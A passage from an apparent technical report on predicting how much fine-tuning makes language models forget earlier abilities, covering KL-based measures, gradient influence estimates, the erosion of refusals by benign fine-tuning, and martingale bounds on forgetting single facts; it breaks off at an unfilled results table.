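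*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier with one-token outputs. Even if every demonstration is correct, learning to prefer one style of correct output over another can move the boundary between classes and disrupt earlier predictions. Reinforcement learning avoids this in this classifier if the classifier starts with no preference among equivalent outputs and the gradients are exact.

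Shenfeld's team used the chemistry questions to test whether reinforcement learning retains old abilities better than SFT because it also learns from wrong answers. They found that the source of the responses mattered more. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, a preference-training method that learned from another model's wrong answers, behaved like SFT.

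Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, also caused far less forgetting than SFT.

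But Chen's results for "Self-SFT" are a problem for forecasts based on likelihood. The researchers sampled five answers to each training prompt from the starting model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. These answers are samples from the correct distribution closest to the starting model, so they should have been nearly ideal data. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and 0.3 after GRPO.

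A likely explanation is that a few long responses cannot represent a whole distribution. ParityMNIST has only ten labels, so a modest sample shows the network how to divide its probability among them. A language model can give an enormous number of correct responses, and SFT on five of them can push it toward those exact wordings. If a model learns to give only one 200-token response, it ends up 36 nats away from the starting model, even if that response had a perplexity of just 1.2 under the starting model. When Chen's team generated new responses at the start of each epoch, the Qwen models forgot little or no more than they did with GRPO. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting from Self-SFT, but the models learned less.

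The advantage of on-policy data may also depend on the training objective. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy data in distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. At the same learning rate, off-policy data caused less forgetting in nearly every comparison, although the learning rate affected forgetting more than the type of data did.

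### Tests of the relation in other models

Chen and colleagues also measured $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ directly on 100 examples from each task's evaluation set. The table gives this value and the average drop, in points, on other tasks. "SFT" means training on answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model | Task | Self-SFT: KL | Drop | SFT: KL | Drop | GRPO: KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
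| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and the drop is 0.52 over these 18 runs. In every row, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the smallest drop. But between the two SFT datasets, the one with the higher KL caused the larger drop in only two of six cases. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation is 0.37, which is not statistically significant for 12 points. KL separates on-policy training from SFT here, but even when measured after training, it is a poor guide to which SFT dataset causes the larger drop.

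The relationship between KL and capability loss also varies across tasks. Llama's GRPO run on Countdown had a KL of 70.6 and lost no points, whereas Qwen's Self-SFT run on MMLU had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14. Response length may explain part of the difference if Chen's team summed KL over tokens, as values near 1,000 suggest.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the relation on raw documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on synthetic news or biomedical text, using several methods, and measured the average KL per token on the training data. These are its correlations with forgetting:

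| Model | Training text | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the four correlations on biomedical text are negative, so in those three more divergence went with less forgetting. But each correlation uses only six points and would have to exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. None does, so these results are weak evidence for or against the relation.

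Padmanabhan and colleagues also had four models rewrite the documents in their own words before training. For both kinds of text, every model scored lower on IFEval after training on the rewrites than after training on the originals. The difference was largest for Qwen3-8B on news, where the score fell from 85.5 to 75.5 with the originals and to 49.9 with the rewrites. Xie's team had found the opposite with safety data. Neither team reported the likelihood of its rewrites, so it is unclear whether the rewrites were no more likely than the original documents or likelihood did not predict the damage.

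Two other studies suggest that the amount of change in a model's outputs is not enough to predict how much it forgets. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and argues that output KL does not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind the model's existing behaviour but learned the new task more slowly. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured change by maximum mean discrepancy instead of KL. An SFT run and an on-policy distillation run had almost identical values, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but retained 83% and 95% of earlier performance.

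Theory gives a clearer link when KL is measured on the old tasks. For any test that scores each response from 0 to 1, *TMS* (2026) proves that

$$|\text{change in average score}| \le \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)}\right],$$

where the prompts $x$ come from that test. The bound holds because a score can change only if the probabilities of the responses change. To guarantee a loss of at most two points, however, a uniform KL could be no more than 0.0002 nats per response.

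*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound and notes that limiting KL on the new task prevents forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old. Harmful requests and mathematics problems are very different, so a small change on one does not guarantee a small change on the other. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why KL on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. In their small network, training steps that changed KL more also tended to point in a direction that increased the loss on clothing, but this does not explain why the two tasks are associated.

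### Forward and reverse KL as training objectives

SFT minimises forward KL, from the data to the model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, from the model to a target that combines the reward with the starting model's behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses this difference to explain when each kind of training causes forgetting.

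They represent old and new behaviour as two clusters of outputs. Let $a$ be the share of old behaviour that an ideal model would keep, and $b$ the share in the model during training. Suppose that the model already represents both clusters correctly and that they don't overlap, so only $b$ can change. If the SFT data contain only new behaviour, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}) = \log\frac{1}{1-b}.$$

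This is lowest when $b = 0$, so SFT removes the old behaviour even though the model represents it perfectly. If a share $\lambda$ of the data shows old behaviour, the best value becomes $b = \lambda$. For reverse KL with a target that keeps the old behaviour,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{target}) = b\log\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a},$$

which is lowest at $b = a$, so the model retains the right amount.

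When the clusters overlap, reverse KL can also shift the old cluster. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the force behind this shift depends on how often the model or the target attributes an old output to the new cluster. For normal distributions with the same spread, the bound on this error contains the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8, so well-separated behaviours interfere very little with each other.

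Reverse KL has an advantage partly because its target includes old behaviour, which the SFT data lack. The theory also describes the result of training indefinitely, whereas a short run could retain much of the old behaviour. For clusters that hardly overlap, its gradient equation implies that $b$ eventually falls only as $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. The theory's model also has no prompts, so any probability given to refusals must be taken from the old behaviour. A language model can learn to refuse harmful requests without refusing mathematics problems. Because the theory predicts complete loss for every SFT dataset without old examples, it cannot rank those datasets.

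Chen's team, who proposed the two-cluster model, found that the result depends on the starting point. In a simulation where the model could represent only one cluster, it lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour when trained with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. When it could represent two clusters, it lost 0.12 with forward KL and almost none with reverse KL. Training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the team moved the new behaviour far enough from the model's starting outputs.

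### The limits of self-distillation

Training a model on its own responses does not guarantee that it stays close to the starting model. Wang and colleagues studied self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which works much like Fu's OPSA, except that the teacher copy of the model sees the solution or similar information instead of a safety instruction. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a fixed copy as the teacher, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 32.7 to 56.4 after the first stage, compared with 44.7 for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, mathematics accuracy had fallen to 34.4 and tool-use accuracy to 9.9, from 48.9 before any training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

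Their theorem explains how on-policy training can still cause unnecessary change. Let $B$ be the distribution over responses that the teacher's token targets define, and $q^\dagger$ the closest distribution to the starting model with the same success rate. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q^\dagger\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,q^\dagger) \ge 0.$$

The excess is zero only if the teacher's targets match the closest distribution. A teacher that was given one solution may favour its method or format over others that work equally well. In the example with three answers, a teacher that always gives the third would add 1.39 nats.

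The theorem concerns only KL, so Wang's team have to assume that forgetting rises with it. They also trained SDPO with a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, which may explain some of the extra forgetting. Like perplexity, a single KL value for the new task would not show which abilities suffer. After the mathematics stage, the SDPO model's accuracy had fallen from 62.9 to 58.7 on graduate science questions and from 81.6 to 74.5 on logic puzzles, but its coding had improved slightly. The largest losses were generally on tests moderately distant from the training domain, similar to the peak that Ramasesh's team found in image classifiers.

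When self-distillation uses a fixed teacher, a forecaster can also sample responses from the starting model before training and calculate, at each token, the KL divergence between its predictions with and without the teacher's extra information. Training once with safety instructions like OPSA's as the extra information and once with worked solutions, at the same learning rate, would show whether a larger initial divergence predicts a larger capability loss.

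## Influence estimates from gradients

An influence estimate can show which ability will suffer, unlike a single perplexity or KL value, because it compares the gradient of the new data with the gradient of one chosen old task. Its simplest form requires only the starting weights.

### A single gradient step

The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on an old task. By the first-order approximation that Sun's team use, a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the old loss by the old gradient times the step:

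$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g_{\text{old}}\cdot(-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}) = -\eta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

For a model with two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a new gradient of (3, 1) give a step of (−0.3, −0.1). If the old gradient is (−0.5, −1), its dot product with the new gradient is −2.5 and the old loss rises by about 0.25. If the old gradient is (0.5, −1), the dot product is 0.5 and the old loss falls by about 0.05.

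A dataset's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so its score is the average of their scores. The same calculation can therefore rank whole datasets and pick out the examples that contribute most to the expected loss.

The estimate is accurate for one small step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, trained a network with 240,000 weights to read handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual change in test loss at each step and found a correlation of 0.978.

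### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an older tool from statistics to machine learning. Suppose one training example $z$ counted slightly more in the training set, and training then settled at the new minimum. The loss on a test example would change, per unit of added weight, by

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z.$$

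$H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its inverse accounts for how the other training examples limit how far the weights move, which is less in directions where the loss curves sharply and more where it is flat.

Suppose the curvature is 20 along the first weight and 2 along the second. With a new gradient of (3, 1), gradient descent moves three times as far along the first weight as along the second. The influence function divides the gradient by the curvatures, which gives (0.15, 0.5), so it predicts more than three times as much movement along the second. This is reasonable if the old data stay in the training set, but ordinary fine-tuning leaves them out, so their loss no longer limits movement along the first weight.

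The formula also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which is not true of a language model. Koh and Liang found that its estimates closely matched the effect of removing single examples and retraining a logistic regression model on digits, and they argue that it stays informative for small neural networks. Inverting the Hessian directly takes on the order of $p^3$ operations for $p$ weights, so they used products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as long to compute as a gradient.

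### Versions for larger models

TracIn, the method that Garima's team introduced, adds up dot products over a training run. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_i$ with learning rates $\eta_i$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z;\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}};\theta_i).$$

A positive score means that training on $z$ should lower the test loss. TracIn does not use the Hessian, but it requires checkpoints from a training run. The scored example does not have to be part of that run, so a team could use the checkpoints from one trial run to score other datasets. The choice of checkpoints matters because the loss flattens and the gradients become small late in training.

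*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trained network with a linear approximation whose inputs are the gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it while roughly preserving dot products. It then applies a formula for logistic regression, with a small substitute for the inverse Hessian, and averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

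Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, adapted TracIn to instruction tuning. Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Train LoRA matrices on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, saving a checkpoint after each.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the update that the Adam optimizer would make for every candidate example, and shorten it by random projection to 8,192 numbers.
3. Compute and shorten the gradients of a few examples of the target task in the same way.
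4. Score each candidate by the cosine similarity between the two, summed over checkpoints and weighted by learning rate.

Xia's team chose cosine similarity because short responses tend to have larger gradients, so selecting by dot product favoured them. They use the scores to select helpful data, but the lowest scores could also be used to find examples likely to harm the target task. Cosine similarity may be less suitable for that purpose because it ignores the size of the gradient, which affects how much damage an update does.

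| Estimate | Main cost | Training needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product at the starting weights | One gradient per example and per old task | None |
| Influence function | The same, plus repeated products with the Hessian | None, if the starting model is near a minimum |
| TracIn | One gradient per example at every checkpoint | A run with saved checkpoints |
| TRAK | Projected gradients from several models | Several runs on random subsets |
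| LESS | 48 GPU-hours of gradients for about 270,000 examples | A LoRA run on 5% of the data |

Only the first two qualify as static measures. Skipping the short training run in LESS removed most of its advantage over random selection. When Xia and colleagues chose data using gradients from Llama 2 7B before that run, the resulting model averaged 46.2 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 with the usual four checkpoints. Part of the difference may come from the formula, because Adam's running averages don't exist before training and the team had to use plain gradients. Still, the result is discouraging for forecasts from the starting weights.

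Xia's team also point out that the scores are additive. An example that appears twice counts twice, although the model probably learns much less from the second copy than from the first. DirectRefusal's thousand identical chains of thought would therefore count a thousand times.

### When the old gradient is zero

Suppose the model has learned the old task so well that its loss is at a minimum. The old gradient is then (0, 0), and the dot product is zero for every possible dataset. The influence function gives zero as well, because it multiplies by the same gradient. Any forgetting has to come from the next term of the Taylor expansion:

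$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx g_{\text{old}}\cdot\Delta\theta + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H_{\text{old}}\,\Delta\theta.$$

With the step of (−0.3, −0.1) and curvatures of 20 and 2, the second term is

$$\tfrac12\left(20\times0.3^2 + 2\times0.1^2\right) = 0.91.$$

Movement along the first weight accounts for 0.90 of this increase. The same step would increase the loss by only 0.10 if both curvatures were 2.

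Recomputing the old gradient during training recovers most of the missing loss. If the model covers the same distance in ten equal steps, the old gradient is zero only at the first step. After that, it equals the curvature times the distance already moved. The ten first-order terms add up to 0.82, and with a hundred smaller steps the total would be 0.90. This is a good reason to use checkpoints, as TracIn and LESS do, but the forecaster needs a trial run to get them.

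Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to language models in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They reason that the gradient of the pretraining loss is small after long pretraining, so forgetting depends mostly on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how sharply the loss curves in that direction. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) start from the same approximation.

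To test it, Watts's team pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with a method that favours flat regions of the loss. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a conventionally pretrained model that had learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when the two kinds of model started with the same pretraining loss. Adding a stage of such training to OLMo-2-1B reduced forgetting after mathematics fine-tuning by 31%. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore forget different amounts when fine-tuned on the same dataset.

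A forecaster could estimate the curvature term for the first step without any training:

$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,g_{\text{new}}^{\top}H_{\text{old}}\,g_{\text{new}}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.91 again. It requires the gradient of the new data and one product with the old task's Hessian, so it requires little more compute than the dot product. But it assumes the run continues in the direction of its first step, and Watts and colleagues warn that low curvature provides no guarantee once the weights leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

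A related second-order signal, the Lie bracket of two tasks, did fairly well in a direct test in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026). The bracket measures how much the result of training depends on which task comes first. It combines each task's curvature with the other's gradient. If the old task's gradient is zero, only the old task's curvature times the new task's gradient remains.

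On three datasets, the bracket predicted slow forgetting better than the penalty from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that discourages changes to weights the old task appears to depend on. The bracket was no better at predicting fast forgetting, and it failed when the old task still had a large gradient. It needs a stored summary of the old task but not the old data, and its advantage shrank as the summary went out of date.

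### Tests in language models

Real benchmarks fall between the two extremes. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may give the right option a probability of only 0.6, so that question still has a sizeable gradient.

This may be why dot products did well in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. The experiments trained Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on the questions they got wrong in each of four tests, then identified the forgotten questions, which the models had answered correctly before training but not after. In all 20 combinations of model and test, among the questions with negative dot products, the most negative third contained more forgotten questions than the third closest to zero. The narrowest margin was 32 to 28, but most were much wider, such as 118 to 0.

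The dot product was a much weaker predictor of how much models forgot. Models forgot from 5% to 100% of the questions in the most strongly opposed third. A simpler measure might also have produced much of the ranking, because a dot product grows with the size of the old gradient, which tends to be larger for questions the model answers with little confidence. Ranking the questions by the probability of the correct answer would be a baseline that needs little compute.

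The same paper tested whether conflicting gradients cause the forgetting. During training, its method froze every weight for which the old and new gradients had opposite signs. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 168 new answers to general knowledge questions and forgot 188 old ones. With the freezing method, it also learned 168 but forgot none. With EWC, it forgot 178. This is strong evidence that gradient conflict matters, but the method requires the old questions during training. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) examines when a first-order estimate can bound forgetting.

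The size of the new gradient may carry information even without its direction. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. From each batch they kept the fifth of the examples whose gradients were closest to the median size. In Qwen3-4B, training on the medical questions normally lowered the GSM8K score by 32.5 points, but with this filter it lowered it by 2.5. These are the largest drops, in points, that any one stage caused:

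| Model | All examples | Random sample | Medium-sized gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.5 | 23.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 10.6 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The filter clearly beat random sampling on the Qwen models but not on Llama. It also did not reduce the average gap between peak and final scores on Qwen2.5-7B or Llama, where ordinary training caused little lasting loss.

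Bach's team describe the examples with the largest gradients as format mismatches, where the model would write at length but the data contain a terse answer. Xia's team had also found larger gradients for shorter responses. Filtering by response length might therefore work nearly as well without computing any gradients. Bach's team recompute the gradients for every batch, so their results do not establish that gradient sizes measured at the starting weights would predict the loss.

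Most other tests concern a different use of influence estimates, tracing a model's output back to its training data. Park's team proposed one that is close to what a forecaster needs. They train models on many random subsets of the data, add up the influence estimates for the examples in each subset, and calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the models' actual outputs. Older influence estimates did poorly on this test for image classifiers and for BERT, a small language model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) applies the test to GPT-2, using 100 subsets that each contain half of the training text. The same test could evaluate forecasts of capability loss if it replaced the test loss with the model's score on an ability it had before fine-tuning.

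Results for language models are mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three influence methods by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question, and the kind of relevance varied between settings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data.

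*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives reasons for such failures, including that it is often unclear whether a fine-tuned model has converged, as the theory requires, and that changing the weights does not necessarily change the model's behaviour. This second problem affects every method in this family. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on an old task would not show how many answers change from right to wrong.

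### Evidence from the loss of refusals

Two studies from 2026 test gradient-based forecasts of the reverse of the alignment tax, where fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests. The same mathematics applies to any behaviour that a later training run might erase, although this report does not count refusal as a capability.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmless instruction examples. They chose the examples either at random or by one of two methods that favour low conflict with safety gradients. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer after fine-tuning.

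| Starting model | Random | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing the least conflicting examples reduced the damage in five of six cases, but more than half of the harmful requests still got unsafe answers in all six. The gradients therefore provide some information about relative damage, but a low conflict score doesn't guarantee safety. Guo's team conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

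They attribute the damage instead to the sharp curvature of refusal behaviour in the last layers. In one part of the final layer, the estimated curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold after training on 100 examples, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. If curvature can change this much in such a short run, an estimate made from the starting weights may soon be out of date. With full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the version with 256 extra safety examples also lost capability, dropping 14 points on MMLU.

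Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why low initial conflict may not last. They expand the path of training over a short time $t$:

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0 \approx -t\,g_{\text{new}} + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H_{\text{new}}\,g_{\text{new}}.$$

Even if the first term avoids every direction that refusals are sensitive to, the second can still point into those directions, because the curvature of the new loss bends the path. The distance moved in a sensitive direction then grows as $t^2$. Since the damage grows with the square of that distance, it increases at least as fast as $t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. The theorem holds only early in training, and it assumes that the starting model is already optimal at refusing, that the sensitive directions are few and sharply curved, and that the path bends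 toward them.

Springer's team tested a simpler score, which multiplies the squared change in the weights by the curvature of safe behaviour. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones, with one exception among seven. It showed no clear relation to the damage with LoRA.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, but it uses the weight changes from the finished run, so it cannot predict the damage before training. Replacing those changes with the first gradient step would make the score a static measure but leave out the bending. Adding the second term of the expansion would capture some of the bending. Springer and colleagues consider such second-order analysis too computationally demanding at present, although this term needs only the product of the Hessian with one gradient, not the full matrix.

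## Bounding the forgetting of single facts

Gradient estimates can rank old facts by risk, but the ranking doesn't show how likely the model is to forget each one. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) ask whether early measurements can put an upper limit on that probability. If so, a developer could list the facts that the model will almost certainly retain after a fine-tuning run.

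### Margins, probes and test runs

Su and Zhang tracked 64 facts in each experiment, using models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Most experiments used invented facts. The model first learned to match each of 320 made-up entities with one of four labels, then trained on 128 new pairs of the same kind, which could displace the old ones. Other experiments used true facts from the public dataset CounterFact that the pretrained model already answered correctly. The model then trained on 256 false statements about other subjects.

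A fact's margin is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival:

$$Y(t) = \log p_t(\text{right answer}) - \log p_t(\text{strongest rival}).$$

If the right answer is twice as probable as its rival, the margin is log 2, or 0.69. A negative margin means the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Runs lasted 40 steps, or 80 in one study, and the researchers checked the margins every ten steps. They counted a fact as forgotten if its margin was negative at any check, even if the margin recovered later.

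The procedure has three stages.

1. In the reference run, the model trains once on the new data with the batches in a fixed order, and the researchers record every margin.
2. For the probes, they go back to each check in the reference run, nudge the weights slightly in one direction and repeat the rest of the run with the same batches. They then do the same with the opposite nudge. Half the difference between the two resulting margins, divided by the size of the nudge, is the response coefficient for that direction.
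3. In the test runs, the model trains another 32 times from the same starting weights, with the batches in a new order each time.

The probes use eight directions, taken from the margin gradients of 16 of the protected facts. The bound uses only the first two stages. The test runs show whether the bound holds.

All the runs in an experiment use the same data, so the bound covers only variation from the batch order. It also excludes every fact that the model got wrong at any check in the reference run, including the check before training, which removed about a third of the protected facts. Su and Zhang call the remaining facts eligible, and for these the bound addresses whether a fact that survived one run would survive another.

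### An accurate local model whose forecasts failed

The response coefficients form a linear model of how small weight changes affect each margin. To test it, Su and Zhang nudged the weights in random combinations of the eight directions. In 15 validation runs on six models, the correlation between predicted and measured margin changes ranged from 0.974 to 0.998.

They then built five forecasts on this local model and preregistered a success criterion for each. All five failed on new data.

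| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| The local model, with normally distributed noise, gives each fact's probability of being forgotten to within 5 points on average | The average error was 6.0 points, all from false alarms |
| Changing the direction of added noise changes the forgetting rate by 14.5 points | The rate changed by 3.2 points (95% interval −4.3 to 10.5) |
| Drift in the response coefficients ranks facts by prediction error | The rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.08 on new facts |
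| Two models with the same margins have the same future | Their futures differed (p = 0.00035) |
| Two gradient directions predict how runs diverge | They predicted how far the runs diverged but not in which direction |

The first forecast came close to its target. The fourth failure matters more for forecasting in general, because it means current margins do not determine what a model will forget. Feng's team had similarly found that examples with nearly equal loss differed fourfold in forgetting.

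The validation tests changed the weights far too little to make a model forget anything. For Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang tested weight changes of up to 0.08, where the local model's relative error was already 37%. The median margin was 0.71, and a weight change of 1 moved a typical margin by about 0.50. Bringing the median margin to zero would therefore take a change of about 1.4, 18 times the largest change they tested, although this estimate relies on extrapolating the local model. The random noise in a 40-step run moves the weights by about 0.77, so every run leaves the tested range, whether or not the model forgets anything.

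### What local measurements can determine

Two theorems make the problem precise. Let $P(A)$ be the true probability of an outcome $A$, such as forgetting a certain fact, and $Q(A)$ the probability according to the local model. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest difference between the two processes at step $t$ inside the checked region. Then

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le \Pr(\text{the run leaves the region}) + \sum_t \varepsilon_t.$$

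The proof matches the random choices of the two processes as closely as possible, so they stay identical until a local error separates them or the real run leaves the region. With a local error of 0.001 per step and a one-in-ten chance of leaving, a forecast for a 40-step run could be wrong by up to 0.14. For Qwen3-0.6B the chance of leaving is practically 1, so the theorem does not rule out a completely wrong forecast.

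The second theorem concerns what happens outside the region. Two smooth training processes can match everywhere inside it, including in their noise and any number of derivatives, yet their probabilities of forgetting can differ by any amount, even after two steps. Measuring curvature would therefore not settle the question either, though Springer and colleagues recommend it because first-order methods miss some of the damage to refusals. This is a worst case, and real networks are presumably less extreme than the processes in the proof, but a forecaster who relies on local measurements still has to make assumptions about untested weights.

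One way to avoid the problem is to keep the run inside the region. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the weights back toward their starting values. It proves that a strong enough pull keeps the weights within a chosen distance of the start, and it bounds the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. However, the proof assumes a squared-error loss, the bound on the gap grows with training time, and too strong a pull makes the model learn less.

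Su and Zhang bound the probability that a margin ever reaches a boundary just above zero, without changing the training. This is a more modest goal than predicting the course of forgetting.

### The Freedman bound

Each batch's gradient differs somewhat from the average gradient, and the response coefficients convert this difference into a change in the margin. These random changes average to zero, so their running total is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. *Freedman's Inequality for Matrix Martingales* (Tropp, 2011) gives a simple form of an inequality that David Freedman proved for such processes in 1975. The inequality limits the probability that a martingale ever passes a given level, as long as its steps and total variance stay within known limits. Because this limit covers the whole path, a single calculation applies to every check in the run.

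For the linear version of the margin, Su and Zhang obtain

$$\Pr(\text{the margin reaches the boundary}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(a-R)^2}{2\bigl(V + c\,(a-R)/3\bigr)}\right).$$

- $a$ is the distance to the boundary: the fact's lowest margin in the reference run, minus 0.01.
- $V$ is the variance of the total random change in the margin, estimated from the probes and then doubled for safety.
- $c$ is the largest change that the noise in one step can cause. It is finite because the training clips long gradients.
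- $R$ allows for changes in the response during the run. The formula measures each batch's noise by its effect on the final margin, but the effect on the margin at step 20 may be different. $R$ is the most that such differences could add up to.

The bound exists only if $R$ is smaller than $a$. Su and Zhang call a fact certified if its bound is below 5%. They also evaluate a simplified version that sets $R$ to zero.

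Suppose a fact has $a = 0.15$, $V = 0.0004$ and $c = 0.02$. With $R = 0$, the bound is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{0.15^2}{2(0.0004 + 0.001)}\right) = \exp(-8.0) = 0.0003.$$

With $R = 0.09$, only 0.06 of the distance remains, and the bound becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{0.06^2}{2(0.0004 + 0.0004)}\right) = \exp(-2.25) = 0.105.$$

The simplified bound limits the probability of forgetting this fact to at most 0.03%, which certifies the fact, while the complete bound gives 10.5% and does not certify it. The complete bound would not apply if $R$ were 0.15 or more.

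$R$ can easily become this large, because it is calculated for noise that is as strong as clipping allows and pushes the same way at every step. At a learning rate of 0.02, a change of 0.075 in the response coefficients over 30 steps is enough to give $R = 2 \times 0.02 \times 30 \times 0.075 = 0.09$. That change is only 15% of a typical response in Qwen3-0.6B, which is 0.50.

### How many facts the bound certifies

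Su and Zhang tested the bounds in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data source, learning rate and random seed. A bound failed in a condition if the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. The Azuma bound in the table replaces the estimated variance with its largest possible value. The last column counts every pairing of a certified fact with a test run.

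| Rule | Eligible facts certified | Conditions with a failure | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|
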